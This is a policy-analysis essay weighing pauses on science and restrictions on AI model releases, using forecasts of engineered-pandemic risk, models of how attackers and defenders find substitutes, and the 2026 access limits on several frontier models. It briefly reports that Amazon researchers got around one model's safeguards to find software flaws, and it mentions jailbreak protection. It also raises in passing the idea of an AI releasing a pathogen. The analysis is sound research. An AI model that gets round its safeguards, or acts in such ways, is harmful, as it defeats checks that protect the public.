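A pause helps only if it delays the danger. Clancy also considers the possibility that the time of perils has already begun, or that science has already made the discoveries that will lead to it. He compares this with a case in which the danger will begin next year unless the world pauses science now. These are the returns to a year of science in each case, with the simple treatment of health:

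| | A pause would delay the danger | Too late to delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' risk | 325 | 330 |
| Experts' risk | 227 | 305 |

If it is too late for a pause to reduce the danger, pausing always does more harm than good, because people give up better health and higher incomes without becoming any safer. A greater danger makes science less valuable, since fewer people survive to benefit from it, but it never makes stopping science worthwhile. Extinction risk doesn't change this, because it is the same with or without the pause.

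Clancy thinks this may well describe the real world. The knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic might already be in published papers, but bad actors might be unable to use it until AI can help them. Since then, scientists have shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses, as Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. This makes it more plausible that AI could provide what bad actors lack, although a demonstration by trained scientists does not show that a terrorist could do the same. Guerra argues that there is still time to build several layers of defence.

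A pause in biology may come too late to reduce the danger from engineered pandemics, while a restriction on AI might not. That is sometimes a good argument against slowing science, but it doesn't justify releasing a model skilled at virology, because the model itself would bring the danger closer.

The gap between the table's columns also shows the value of delaying the danger without stopping the rest of science. It is 5 at the superforecasters' risk and 78 at the experts'. Suppose governments could pause only the most dangerous research and still delay the time of perils by a full year. Counting only deaths, the pause would be worthwhile if it sacrificed less than about 1.5% of the benefits of science at the superforecasters' risk, or less than about 26% at the experts'.

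Clancy treats science as a single block, so his verdict on pausing all of it is weak evidence about pausing a small part. He mentions gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or deadly, as a possible exception to his general advice. Von Neumann thought there was no lasting way to isolate research that contains most of the danger and little of the benefit.

Faster science might also end the danger sooner. Researchers responded quickly to COVID-19, and about 5% of new academic papers published after May 2020 were about it. If science brings forward both the start of the time of perils and the defences that end it, a pause only delays the dangerous years. The experts' forecasts in the tournament give this idea some support. Clancy calculates that they imply a yearly chance of an engineered pandemic of 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, falling to 0.13% after that, although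 nobody asked the experts how much of the fall they attributed to science.

Small improvements in safety would not be enough to offset the extinction risk. An extra year in the time of perils must be weighed against about 50 years of reduced danger, the average wait for an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. A year of science would therefore need to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally cuts ordinary death rates by about 0.26%.

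### Weak points in the inputs

The experts' extinction figure comes from a survey held after the tournament, which only seven of the 14 biological experts completed, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The organisers had deliberately recruited some people with an interest in existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

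The question about extinction also received less scrutiny than the others. The organisers worried that a detailed discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas, so they kept the question out of the main tournament and asked for a number without a written explanation. Clancy values these forecasts partly because superforecasters and experts had exchanged arguments. They did so about pandemics that kill more than 1% of people, but mostly not about extinction. This matters a lot because extinction accounts for about 59% of the experts' extra risk of death, and for all of the separate extinction term.

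The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no bioweapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but they also gave a median 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by then. Accidents could explain part of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two questions, or may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself.

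Other forecasts fall between the two groups. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 0.17% chance that a biological catastrophe would kill more than 95% of people by 2100. Spread over the years after 2038, that is about 0.0027% a year. If such an event counts as extinction, the break-even value of the future is between about 1,100 and 5,300 years of present welfare, depending on how the calculation treats health.

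Clancy assumes that an additional year of science would be worth as much as an average one. It would be worth less if researchers pursue the most promising ideas first. His estimate that a pause would slow technology by 25% is already fairly modest, because he assumes that inventors would keep using older science, but it includes guesses he admits are a bit arbitrary. Halving both the income and health benefits would lower the parent's break-even risk from about 0.2% to 0.1%. That is still more than twice the experts' forecast, so the result for deaths alone would hold. The extinction thresholds would fall by more than half, because the harm from the extra dangerous year would stay the same.

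A more serious weakness is the assumed 2% annual chance that past trends stop applying. Clancy based most of it on an Open Philanthropy panel whose members gave odds of between roughly 10% and 45% that AI would match human abilities in general by 2043. Someone who expects this sooner should use a higher figure, which would change the result substantially. With the simple treatment of health and everything else unchanged, raising the chance from 2% to 4% a year cuts the break-even risk from 0.15% to about 0.03%, just below the experts' forecast. At 8%, the break-even risk also falls below the superforecasters' forecast, so the pause comes out ahead on both forecasts even without considering extinction.

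This happens because the danger arrives in 15 years and the benefits in 74. If AI is likely to transform society before the benefits arrive, most of them drop out of the calculation. That may be more a fault in the model than a reason to pause science, because the model assumes that today's discoveries make no difference once trends break, and it keeps the 74-year lag even though AI might shorten it. Still, Clancy's favourable verdict on science depends on the world staying fairly ordinary for a long time.

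Clancy's returns should not be applied to a single AI model, both because the benefit at stake is much smaller and because the lag is different. His method weights a drug that reaches patients in ten years at 82% and benefits 74 years away at 22%, so each unit of the drug's benefit counts between three and four times as much. He left out AI's own dangers partly because company laboratories, not academic science, drive its progress.

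### Newer forecasts of biological risk

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) dealt more directly with AI, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

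Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts already imply the higher risk. But the experts may have been wrong about what the test measures. A model can answer questions about experiments very well without making an untrained person any good at doing them.

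The effect of this increase on Clancy's calculation depends on how many people such an epidemic would kill. If the average epidemic killed 10 million people, an extra 1.2 percentage points of epidemic risk each year would add 0.0015 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death, a little less than the superforecasters' figure in the tournament. The average epidemic would have to kill about 880 million people to reach Clancy's lower break-even of 0.1315%.

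A much more pessimistic estimate multiplies every level of danger by five. The experts' extra risk of death would then be about 0.19% a year, above both of Clancy's break-evens, and a pause would be better on deaths alone. At the superforecasters' risk, the future would need to be worth only about 3,800 years of present welfare for the pause to be worthwhile, instead of about 19,000. The study does not support a fivefold increase at every level, since it covered epidemics with 100,000 deaths, and AI might help people cause such epidemics without making extinction five times as likely. Some forecasters in 2022 had probably also allowed for progress in AI, in which case multiplying their figures would count the same danger twice.

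Laboratory evidence has since lowered the forecasts. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 AI models, in some cases without their biological safeguards. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median prediction from 77 forecasters had been 27% with AI and 12% without.

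After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the result offers less reassurance about newer models.

The trial also gives some evidence about whose forecasts to trust. The median superforecaster predicted that 16% of novices would succeed with AI, while the median virologist predicted 40%. This fits Clancy's preference for superforecasters, although the groups were small and Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for beginners, which would not necessarily make them worse at judging what a trained attacker could do.

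Forecasts of catastrophes from any cause vary. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The panel's experts put the chance at 10% in May and June 2026, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put it at 9% and experts at 20%. The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, and their median was 19% in September 2026. These forecasts cover war, AI and all other causes as well as disease, so they cannot replace Clancy's inputs. In late 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page gave a 7% chance of a major biological event caused by bioengineering before 2030, but that figure cannot replace Clancy's inputs either,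 because it includes diseases of animals and plants.

The newer evidence of higher risk makes a delay more valuable, but if the added risk comes from AI, pausing laboratory science may do little to delay it. The case for restricting AI is clearer. Williams and colleagues asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a major epidemic if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median estimate was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% with closed model weights, protection against users tricking models into ignoring their safeguards, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Those measures would remove nearly 90% of the added risk while leaving most of science alone. However, the forecasters were guessing about policies that nobody had fully tried, and the study did not estimate how much legitimate research the measures would block.

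## When a restriction delays defenders more than attackers

A restriction on an AI model prevents harm only if it slows down the people who would cause that harm, and some of them can get the same capability in other ways. An intelligence service can steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or switch to a rival's model, while the two people who look after a hospital's network may have to wait until somebody gives them a tool they can run. Commey builds his model of delaying a single AI release around this difference.

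### Three groups and four release policies

The model has three groups of users:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when a company withholds its model.
- Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is cheap and easy to get, so their numbers grow when access becomes easier.
- Distributed defenders are the many separate maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and networks.

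The company chooses between four policies:

- Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets it later.
- With safeguarded open weights, anyone can download the model, which refuses some harmful requests by default.
- With minimally restricted open weights, anyone can download it and few defaults get in the way.

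Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so Commey assigns them the same capability under both open policies. Safeguards can still deter opportunists, but they also hinder legitimate work. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so he counts a one-time irreversible loss against each open policy.

He ranks the policies by their total welfare:

*welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harm − irreversible loss*

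The benefits are broad and include privacy, competition and freedom from dependence on one supplier. One part of the harm is misuse by opportunists. The other part grows with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries can do and what defenders can do.

### How long each group waits

Under controlled access, each group waits a random time for a substitute that is good enough for the task. The hazard rate, λ, is constant, and if a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, a group that would succeed in stealing the model at a rate of 0.40 a year and find a rival's version at 0.55 a year has a combined rate of 0.95 a year.

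That total is Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, who wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait an average of 1.43 years. Commey chose these values as illustrations. Under them, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

To compare the groups, he calculates how many discounted years each can expect to have the capability, where ρ is the discount rate:

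*A = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]*

At an illustrative discount rate (ρ) of 5%, having the capability from today is worth 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 discounted years. Waiting multiplies this by λ ÷ (λ + ρ), which is 0.95 ÷ 1.00 for adversaries and 0.70 ÷ 0.75 for defenders. That leaves adversaries with 19 discounted years and defenders with about 18.7, so the restriction gives adversaries an advantage of about a third of a discounted year.

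For any positive discount rate ρ, the fraction λ ÷ (λ + ρ) rises with λ, so adversaries gain an access advantage exactly when their λ is higher than the defenders' λ.

The restriction still slows the adversaries in this example. They lose one discounted year of access, while defenders lose about one and a third. If a year of adversary access did over a third more damage than a year of defender access prevented, the restriction would still reduce harm, even before counting opportunists.

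Attackers will not always find a substitute before defenders do. In Commey's account, a group finds one sooner if it values the capability more, is better at getting round restrictions or finds the effort less burdensome. A ransomware gang probably has a stronger motive than a volunteer who maintains free software, but a large bank can buy tools that a small gang cannot.

### What release adds after a year

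A policymaker may care more about who can do what by a certain date. Release adds little to a group that would have found a substitute by then anyway:

*capability added = usefulness × e^(−λ × years)*

If the capability is equally useful to everyone, the baseline rates give these results after one year:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
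| Distributed defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | close to 0% | nearly 1 |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. How much that matters depends on what opportunists can do with the model. Someone who wants to send convincing scam emails needs little besides the model, but breaking into a well-defended network may take skills and patience that the model does not supply.

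The comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries is also fairly fragile. If the capability were at least 28% more useful for attack than for defence, adversaries would gain at least as much as defenders. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Adversaries then gain 0.68 from release, and defenders gain 0.61.

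### How quickly substitutes arrive

Nobody has measured these rates directly. The closest evidence is the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models with similar skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

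On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

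An average wait of six months would mean a rate of 2 a year, more than twice Commey's baseline for adversaries. But a particular group may need more or less time than the lag between two release dates. A spy agency might steal a model within weeks, and a small hospital might be unable to run an open model at all. For example, the developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, recommended at least 64 AI chips to run it. The lags also mostly concern closed models that the public could already use, and rivals can train their own models on the answers those models give. Withholding a model completely might therefore make the lag longer.

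A substitute may also be only partly adequate. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. In Commey's model, a group has either an adequate substitute or none, so an analyst would have to decide for each task whether an AI model like Kimi K3 is good enough.

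The kind of substitute matters as well as how soon it arrives. He assumes that each group's wait is independent of the others' and that restriction continues to keep most opportunists out. Those assumptions fit theft by a state but fit poorly when the substitute is an open model, which everyone can download on the same day. Defenders would then wait no longer than adversaries for the download, though they might still need longer to put the model to use.

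### When adversaries are fast enough to justify release

The sooner adversaries would find a substitute, the less a company gains by withholding its model. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey shows that controlled access and broad release are equally good for at most one value of the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. If adversaries find them faster than that, broad release is better.

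Suppose sophisticated adversaries would do an extra $10bn of damage a year with the capability. Suppose also that, leaving those adversaries aside, release beats control by $4bn a year after subtracting opportunistic misuse. At a 5% discount rate, $4bn a year for ever is worth $80bn today. Control saves $10bn a year until the adversaries find a substitute, which is worth:

*$10bn ÷ (λ + 0.05)*

This equals $80bn when λ is 0.075, an average wait of about 13 years. Release is therefore better if adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that, even though the extra damage they would do is two and a half times the other gains from release.

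There may be no such threshold. If opportunistic misuse would do more harm than release does good, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. Release is better even if they would never find one, provided the other gains from release exceed $10bn a year.

Release wins so easily in this example because the $4bn a year never stops. If defenders and other users could switch to the same substitute when it arrived, the $4bn would stop along with the $10bn. Control would then be $6bn a year better until then and no worse afterwards, so release would never be the better choice.

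Commey makes some of the gains permanent because controlled access reaches fewer defenders, and those shut out might have covered programs, languages and countries that nobody else does. He finds that the threshold falls as this kind of independent work becomes more productive. The argument is strong if the substitute is a stolen copy that only criminals share, but much weaker if it is an open model that the same defenders can download.

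### An adversary that already has the capability

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does nothing to slow that state down. It may still keep the model from opportunists and avoid an irreversible loss. Commey finds that safeguarded open release is better than control when:

*extra benefit + extra defence − extra misuse > ρ × irreversible loss*

The three terms on the left are yearly flows. Suppose release would bring $0.8bn a year in general benefits and prevent $0.9bn of harm through better defence, but add $0.7bn of opportunistic misuse. The net gain is $1bn a year. If release also carries an expected irreversible loss of $30bn, the discount rate decides the matter:

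| Discount rate | Value today of $1bn a year | Irreversible loss | Result of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50bn | $30bn | +$20bn |
| 5% | $20bn | $30bn | −$10bn |

The two policies are equal at a discount rate of about 3.3%. A lower rate favours release here because the loss counts in full on the day of release, while the gains arrive over many years. Other kinds of delay can reverse this timing.

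The calculation also assumes that the $1bn yearly gain continues forever, which is unlikely for a single AI model. At a 2% discount rate, the gains would have to last about 46 years to cover the $30bn. If a better model replaced this one after five years, the gains would be worth less than $5bn. A company could then justify release only if the irreversible loss were much smaller or the yearly gain much larger.

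### Whether defenders can use a head start

A defender-first window gives defenders a useful head start only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

The first part is the chance that deployment beats the substitute when time is unlimited. The second is the chance that at least one of them has happened by the end of the window. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, an average of 4.8 months. The middle row of the table uses a faster substitute, and the last uses the rates from his example of a nearly useless window:

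| Average time to deploy | Average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 38% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Extending a window from six months to a year helps much less than might be expected from the extra time, and slow defenders gain almost nothing from it. If the head start is the window's only benefit and waiting does some harm, the best length shrinks to zero as substitutes arrive faster.

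Assuming a constant hazard rate may make short windows look worse than they are. Under that assumption, a substitute could appear on the second day, whereas the open models that AISI tested took at least four months to catch up. If a substitute always arrived after exactly six months, a six-month window would succeed 71% of the time instead of 50%, and a longer window would add nothing.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the same choice as a race over individual software flaws, played in weekly rounds. An attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit. A defender must find it and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The researchers estimated how often each step would succeed with each of five successive AI models.

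Their estimates imply that if both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to build a working exploit, while a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks. The effects of giving both sides a better model therefore do not cancel out. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' overall welfare barely changed.

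A defender-first window was the best policy in 80–95% of the researchers' simulations, depending on the model released. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks when each side had two flaws to work on and 12 weeks when each had one. The finding that some window helps is therefore much firmer than any estimate of its best length. Even the success rates come from five simulated security experts, all run on the same AI model.

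Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers keep the older model until the company releases the new one. They leave out the substitutes that are central to Commey's model. The 168-day window is about five and a half months, well within the lag that AISI measured, so attackers might have caught up before it closed.

Software companies have dealt with a similar question for decades. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor first and makes it public later. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines how long that delay should be. In its model, the best delay is limited, because a vendor needs time to write a patch but may put the work off without a deadline. The usual delay is now 90 days, sometimes with another 30.

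Commey's formula leaves out this incentive because it assumes defenders work at the same speed however long the window is. If cutting the window from twelve months to six made them twice as fast, the chance of success would rise from 70% to 80% at his baseline adversary rate. A company that ties early access to patch deadlines might therefore achieve more with a shorter window.

Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and its result is similar to the argument about substitutes. Disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Secrecy protects users less if the hacker is likely to find the flaw anyway.

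Another problem with disclosure is that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that an open model could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Counting the patches written while defenders have early access therefore overstates how many people that access has protected.

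### What the simulations show

To compare all four policies at once, Commey uses a version of the model in which harm grows faster as the gap between adversaries and defenders widens. The company can choose a defender-first window of up to two years. His formulas and baseline values give the following breakdown, in arbitrary units of welfare:

| | Controlled access | Defender-first window (1.72 years) | Safeguarded open weights | Minimally restricted open weights |
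|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad benefits | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from the capability gap | −1.62 | −1.04 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
| Irreversible loss | 0 | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Cost of running the window | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.96 |

Safeguarded open-weight release beats controlled access here because of its broad benefits, which Commey assumed. It also narrows the gap between adversaries and defenders, but the extra opportunistic misuse cancels that gain, so it doesn't reduce harm overall. If the extra benefit of release were half as large, safeguarded release would fall slightly behind controlled access.

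The defender-first window narrowly gives the best result, but almost none of its advantage over safeguarded release comes from the head start, because the harm from the capability gap is about the same under both. The advantage comes from postponing opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss. Postponement matters a lot in this model because future harm is discounted at 35% a year, so a harm ten years away counts for only about 3% of the same harm today. The best window is also close to the two-year limit Commey set, and he warns against reading its length as a recommendation.

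The best option changes with the inputs. Minimally restricted weights are best when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards then have little to prevent. As misuse rises, safeguarded weights become the best option, followed by the defender-first window. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

Commey then varied 13 inputs together, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly across ranges that he chose. He repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges:

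| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access wins in only 7.7% of combinations and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. Controlled access can therefore look like a rare exception or a match for safeguarded release, depending on which values an analyst considers. These shares count combinations of assumptions, and nobody knows which combinations are realistic, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Some wins are also very small. In the main ranges, 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins are by less than 0.01 units.

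The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of adversary rates. It rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of opportunistic misuse, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% between the lowest and highest quarters of assumed benefits. The model's main argument depends on the speed of sophisticated adversaries, but that speed affects the choice less than the amount of opportunistic misuse or the size of the forgone benefit.

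All three exercises keep the discount rate at 35%. They also keep the policies' benefits in the same order, though the differences between them can shrink or grow together. Commey calls this ordering his most consequential structural assumption. The model omits leaks from the selected defenders, patches that do not work, and the possibility that attackers learn from what defenders do.

In Commey's baseline, everyone can use an open model effectively on the day of its release. When Commey adds delays between release and effective use, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders can use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can. That condition is hard to meet if defenders need to test every change and attackers do not.

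The model ranks policies by their value to society, but a company may rank them differently. A company that sells access to its AI earns money from a restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may restrict too much. Another company may release too freely because open weights attract customers to its other products, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

### Lessons from publishing AI research

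Many of the same questions came up in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake text. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students rebuilt the model to show how easy it was.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether those arguments apply to AI. They list the conditions that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. One is whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Commey later turned into his substitute rates. Another is whether people can use the knowledge. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to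 make it themselves.

Their main doubt is whether defenders can counter other misuses of AI as easily as they can fix software flaws. A vendor can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch to everyone automatically, but many misuses exploit social habits. In one case criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Biological attacks can be just as hard to defend against, since some viruses have no vaccine. In Commey's terms, the model would then be of little use to defenders, so the longer wait caused by the restriction would not matter much. His argument for release is therefore strongest for models that find and fix software flaws, and much weaker for models skilled at fraud or virology.

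Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey's substitute rates include releases by competitors, so two rival companies that use them could each justify releasing a model by pointing to the other. His approach is the better guide to what a company's own restriction would achieve if it cannot influence the other companies. But a government or industry body that can bind all of them would overestimate how quickly substitutes arrive if it used his rates.

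Removing those releases would not necessarily make restriction look better. Suppose rivals' open models account for 0.50 of both baseline rates, and every developer agrees to hold back. The adversaries' rate falls from 0.95 to 0.45 and the defenders' from 0.70 to 0.20, so adversaries wait 2.2 years on average and defenders wait five. At a 5% discount rate, the adversaries' advantage grows from a third of a discounted year to two years, because defenders relied more on public releases and had fewer alternatives. The agreement would keep opportunists out for longer, but defenders would fall further behind unless it also gave a wide range of them access.

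## What recent access limits have delayed

The first section used invented blocked shares, and Commey chose his waiting times as illustrations. The restrictions that AI companies imposed in 2026 make it possible to look for real figures. The two most important are the blocked share and how long the block lasted. Companies have published most of the dates but few of the shares.

These delays all concern particular models or findings, not science as a whole or superintelligence.

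| Restriction | Who had access | Who waited | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from 2 June | Other security teams | 26 weeks until they could apply for a model of this class |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, from 14 April | Security firms, organisations and researchers vetted by OpenAI | Everyone else | OpenAI gave no end date |
| Biology limits on Claude Fable 5, from 9 June | A few vetted scientists, later on | People with health questions, and research biologists | 59 days for most health questions; researchers without vetted access were still waiting in November |
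| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Nobody at first | All customers | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, announced 5 December | The US government and at least one company | Everyone else | Unknown, because the companies are withholding the dates |

### What the Mythos partners achieved

The first 50 or so partners build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The public could use Opus 4.6, so the comparison gives some idea of what outsiders lacked. But the two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

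Only one of the reported gains has a dollar figure. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5m. To put a value on the 10,000 flaws, an analyst would need to know how many of them attackers would have found and used, which nobody has measured.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they have a patch. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. That count came early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, and it probably misses some unannounced patches. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

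Giving more people Mythos Preview in April and May might mostly have lengthened the queue of open-source flaws waiting for volunteers to patch them. Companies that repair their own code do not have to wait for volunteers, so a better model might have helped them immediately. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. It is unknown how many more they would have fixed with Mythos Preview.

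Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the true number is 200,000, the programme's 200 partners made up 0.1% of them. The share of benefits blocked was far less than the remaining 99.9%, because Anthropic chose partners whose work protects many other people, and the organisations it left out could also use weaker public models. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

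### How long security teams waited

How long people waited depended on what they wanted the model for. Those who wanted help with ordinary programming waited nine weeks from the announcement, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. But when users asked Fable 5 to look for security flaws, its safeguards passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Existing partners received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

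Anthropic lifted part of this limit with Fable 5.1, which came out by early October. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use that model to find flaws, but its safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits, test networks by attacking them, or scan compiled programs for flaws. On 6 October, Anthropic also opened a three-level access programme through which other security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.1.

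The models available to attackers were improving during the same months. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Lee and Barry estimate that open-weight models lag by six to seven months, which would put an open-weight match for Mythos Preview in October or November. Most security teams could first apply for a comparable model at about that time, so the restriction gave them little time to use one before attackers might be able to download one too. The teams had some protection before then, because the partners were patching software that everyone uses.

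### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, the leak rate for this skill was close to 100%, and the suspension prevented almost no misuse of it.

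The suspension blocked far more use than the ordinary safeguards did. Anthropic's early data showed those safeguards triggering in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. At 5%, with steady demand, they would take 380 days to interrupt as many sessions as the suspension prevented in 19 days. In both cases people could use another Claude model, so they lost only the difference in quality. This comparison treats all sessions as equally valuable, but the interrupted sessions include much of the security and biology work in which a better model could matter most.

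Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more.

### OpenAI checks the user

OpenAI's approach depends more on who is asking. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that a programme begun in February would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users get existing models with fewer interruptions. Those who pass further checks can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can examine a compiled program without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

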